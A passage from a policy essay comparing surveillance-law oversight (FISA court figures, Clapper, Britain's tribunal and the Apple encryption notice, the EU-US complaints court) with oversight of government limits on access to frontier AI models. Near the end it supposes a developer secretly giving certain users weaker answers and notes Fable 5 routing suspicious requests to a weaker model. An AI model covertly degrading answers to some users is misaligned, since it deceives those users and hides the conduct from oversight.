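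OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 after a request, and no order is publicly known. If Congress protects AI developers from customers' lawsuits over such restrictions, it could limit the protection to restrictions made under written orders that cite a legal power. Developers would then want the order in writing, and a judge or inspector could later read it.

### Proving that someone is watching

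In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They regularly spoke with foreigners who were likely targets, and some had begun flying abroad to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could only guess whether the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do it and pick up their own conversations. The Court also held that money they spent avoiding a speculative danger did not count as an injury.

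During the case, someone suggested that the government could tell the judge privately whether it was watching the plaintiffs. Alito objected that a terrorist could then sue to find out, since the judge's next step would reveal the answer. He also said his ruling did not put the programme beyond review, because a company could challenge a directive. His example was the case brought by Yahoo, whose name the government was still keeping secret.

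Just over three months later, in June 2013, the press published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. It required part of Verizon to give the agency its customers' call records every day. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), an appeals court in New York accepted that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, had standing, and ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection. The test for standing had not changed, but the ACLU now had the order as evidence, and because it covered every customer, the group did not have to guess whether it had been targeted.

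Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, does not demand this kind of proof. Complainants need to show only that their situation puts them at potential risk. The tribunal can then examine the agencies' files. It can also work from "assumed facts" and decide whether certain surveillance would be lawful if it had happened. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights also let a magazine editor challenge Russia's interception law without evidence that anyone had listened to his calls, because the law could affect any mobile phone user and Russian courts offered no effective remedy.

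In 2015, two years after the American case failed as speculative, the British tribunal found that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, had kept some of Amnesty's messages for longer than its rules allowed. Such findings are rare. A complainant who loses normally learns only that the tribunal made no finding in their favour, which can mean either that their communications were not intercepted or that they were intercepted lawfully.

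### What judges, outside lawyers and inspectors have caught

Critics often accuse the American surveillance court of approving almost everything. By the Justice Department's count, it refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. The count left out applications that officials changed or withdrew after hearing the court's concerns. The federal courts later began publishing fuller figures, and in 2016 the court dealt with 1,752 applications and certifications as follows:

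| Result in 2016 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as submitted | 1,378 | 78.7% |
| Changed by the court | 339 | 19.3% |
| Refused in part | 26 | 1.5% |
| Refused entirely | 9 | 0.5% |

The court changed almost one in five applications, so its judges were clearly reading them. The figures don't show how much the changes mattered or what the judges missed by hearing only one side.

The case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, suggests that judges reviewing secret applications can miss a lot. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved surveillance of him four times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. One omission was that the FBI had not told the judges that Page had previously given the CIA information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. Page could have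 pointed this out, but he did not know about the applications.

Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint security-cleared outside lawyers to advise it when a case raises a new or important legal question. In 2018 such lawyers helped it examine the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data. The court found that the FBI was not properly recording its searches for Americans' messages, and the review court upheld that finding in 2019. These lawyers represent no client, and the judges decide when to appoint them, although a 2024 law makes appointment the default in the yearly review of Section 702.

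The most striking evidence of misuse also came from the FBI's searches. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper ones, including some for protesters and political donors. The FBI tightened its approval rules, and Congress put them into law in 2024. The FBI's count of its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The inspector general reported in 2025 that compliance had improved but that internal and external oversight was still critical, according to California Insider. The same article quotes a House member who doubted that the FBI knew how many searches it had run. Even so, this is good evidence that supervision can change an agency's behaviour, though the change took several years and depended on records that the court had forced the FBI to keep.

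The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had access to secrets and published much of what it found. In 2014 it reported that it could not identify a single case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme in that form the next year. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member when it needs three to act. A judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. The board can't be relied on to keep scrutinising the president's officials if the president can remove its members.

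Companies also publish transparency reports. US law lets them report the number of national security orders they receive only in bands, such as 0–499 for a six-month period, so readers can't tell whether a company received none or 499. Twitter sued for permission to publish exact numbers and lost in 2023. The bands show roughly how widely the government uses its powers, but not whether any particular order was justified.

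### Apple and the British government

In early 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep access to customers' encrypted backups. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain its ability to help with investigations. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts backups with keys that only the user's devices hold, so Apple can't read them. In February Apple withdrew the feature for British users. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

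The British government wanted to keep the entire case secret, including the existence of a hearing. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the tribunal called a completely secret hearing a "truly extraordinary step" and put a notice on its website without the parties' names. On April 7 it also rejected the government's request to hide the parties' names and what the case was about. This was a heavy defeat for the government, because the law obliged the judges to accept its assessment of the security risk unless that assessment was irrational or legally flawed.

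In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times later reported a new order, apparently limited to the UK. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of "a change of circumstances", and Apple brought another in July 2026, according to the judgment of Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Like Bernstein in America, Apple had to start again after the government altered the measure it was challenging.

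The tribunal combined Apple's new claim with one by campaign groups including Privacy International and Liberty. It divided the September hearing into three parts:

| Part | Who took part | Who argued for the absent side |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The government, Apple and the campaign groups, in public | No side was absent |
| Private | The government and Apple | The tribunal's own lawyer, for the groups |
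| Closed | The government | The tribunal's own lawyer, for Apple and the groups |

On November 19 the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. They inferred that officials had authorised earlier press briefings about it, so confirmation would add little to what an enemy already knew (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). They remarked that anyone with "even a passing interest" had already heard about the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). Nine months earlier, Britain's information regulator had allowed the government to refuse to say whether it held information about the notice, but under a separate law with a broad exemption for material about the security services (ICO, 2026, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*).

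The content of the notice is still secret. The tribunal expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful, and new British users still can't turn on the encryption feature. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a fair point, but judges and voters can't check a decision they don't know about, and the tribunal took almost two years to confirm what newspapers had reported at the start.

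Apple also needed Britain's permission to talk to the US government. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let the company brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Nothing in the public record suggests that Lutnick's letter placed similar limits on Anthropic. Anthropic announced the letter the same evening, and most of what followed, including Legion's lawsuit and the questions from Congress, depended on that announcement.

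### A court that can't tell complainants the answer

The United States created a complaints system for some foreigners in 2022, mainly to protect transatlantic business. The EU's highest court had twice struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to America, largely because Europeans had too little protection from US surveillance.

Under the new system, a European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a national data protection authority without having to prove anything. A civil liberties official in the US intelligence community investigates. The complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, where three judges from outside the government review the file and can order the agencies to fix a violation. The complainant is absent from the closed hearing, so a security-vetted lawyer, called a cleared advocate, represents their interests there and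 can send the complainant written questions.

When the review ends, every complainant receives the same answer, that the review either found no violation or led the court to order a remedy. Complainants don't learn which happened, or whether they were under surveillance. This protects intelligence operations, and a complainant may have won. But complainants can't tell whether the system works, and can't easily explain to a higher court what went wrong.

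Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement that relies on this system, arguing in part that the review court was not independent. The General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025 (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). According to heise online's *Data transfer to US*, the General Court judged American protections as they stood when the European Commission approved them in July 2023, before the oversight board lost its quorum.

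Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, 2025. JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* points out that this court has been more sceptical of American surveillance than the General Court, since it struck down both earlier agreements. Duball's (2026) *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* reports that in November 2026 American and European officials, who run the system and could be expected to defend it, said they were not worried about the litigation or about a recent US Supreme Court ruling on the independence of regulators.

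### What would transfer to AI access

The table compares these devices with what they might do for decisions about frontier models.

| Device in surveillance law | Equivalent for access decisions | Would it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly court approval of rules | A judge reviews the partner criteria and the classified threshold | Partly; models may change faster than the rules |
| Company's right to challenge an order | The developer asks a judge to change or cancel a restriction | Yes, if the developer dares to use it |
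| Cleared advocates | A vetted lawyer argues for users in closed hearings | Yes |
| Complaints without proof | Users ask a tribunal to check for hidden restrictions | Only for restrictions that users can't see |
| Inspectors general | An inspector samples refusals and emergency orders | Yes, but usually after the harm |
| Oversight board | A cleared board reports on the whole programme | Only if the president can't empty it |
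| Reports in numerical bands | Published totals of applicants, refusals and restrictions | Yes, and exact totals would usually be safe |
| The same answer for everyone | A refusal that reveals nothing | Poorly, because the applicant already knows the result |

A right to challenge would be the simplest to copy. If Anthropic had filed a petition on June 13 under the Section 702 timetable, a judge would have had to take a first look by June 18 and rule by July 13. That last deadline would have fallen almost two weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls. The first look would have been more useful, since officials would have had to prepare a defence of the order within days. But Anthropic might not have filed at all, because it needed officials' goodwill to release new models, a worry that phone and email companies don't normally have.

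A cleared advocate could question an order even if the developer was afraid to. In a closed hearing about the June 12 letter, the advocate could have asked why the order covered Mythos 5, whether anyone had tried the jailbreak on weaker models, and what evidence linked SK Telecom to China. The British three-part hearing would suit such a case. The legal question of whether hosted access is an export belongs in the open part, the details of the jailbreak in the private part with Anthropic present, and any intercepted messages in the closed part.

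In Britain, advocates who have read the secret file normally can't discuss it with the people they represent, so they may miss a mistake that a client would notice at once. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under severe restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), it refused the same guarantee to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A hospital that fails a security check for Mythos is probably in a position closer to the immigration officer's, because nobody is restricting its freedom. Congress could still require officials to give the hospital a short summary whenever that would not expose a source. An AI users' advocate would need to collect information from hospitals and banks before opening the file.

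The biggest difference between interception and access is that a customer who loses a model usually knows it. Legion did not need a leaked document to show that Fable 5 had stopped working. Amnesty lost its case in 2013 because it could not show that its communications were being intercepted. Customers who lose a model mostly avoid that problem, but they don't know why they lost access. There is also less excuse for refusing to confirm or deny a decision when the customer, such as a hospital with a rejection email, already knows about it.

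Some restrictions could still go unnoticed. A company might never learn that officials had removed it from a draft list of partners before anyone invited it to apply. A developer could also follow a secret request to give certain users weaker answers. Nothing suggests this has happened, but Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to a weaker model as a safeguard, so the technology exists. A user who noticed only that the answers had got worse would be in much the same position as Amnesty. To handle such complaints, a tribunal would have to accept them without proof and check the developer's records itself.
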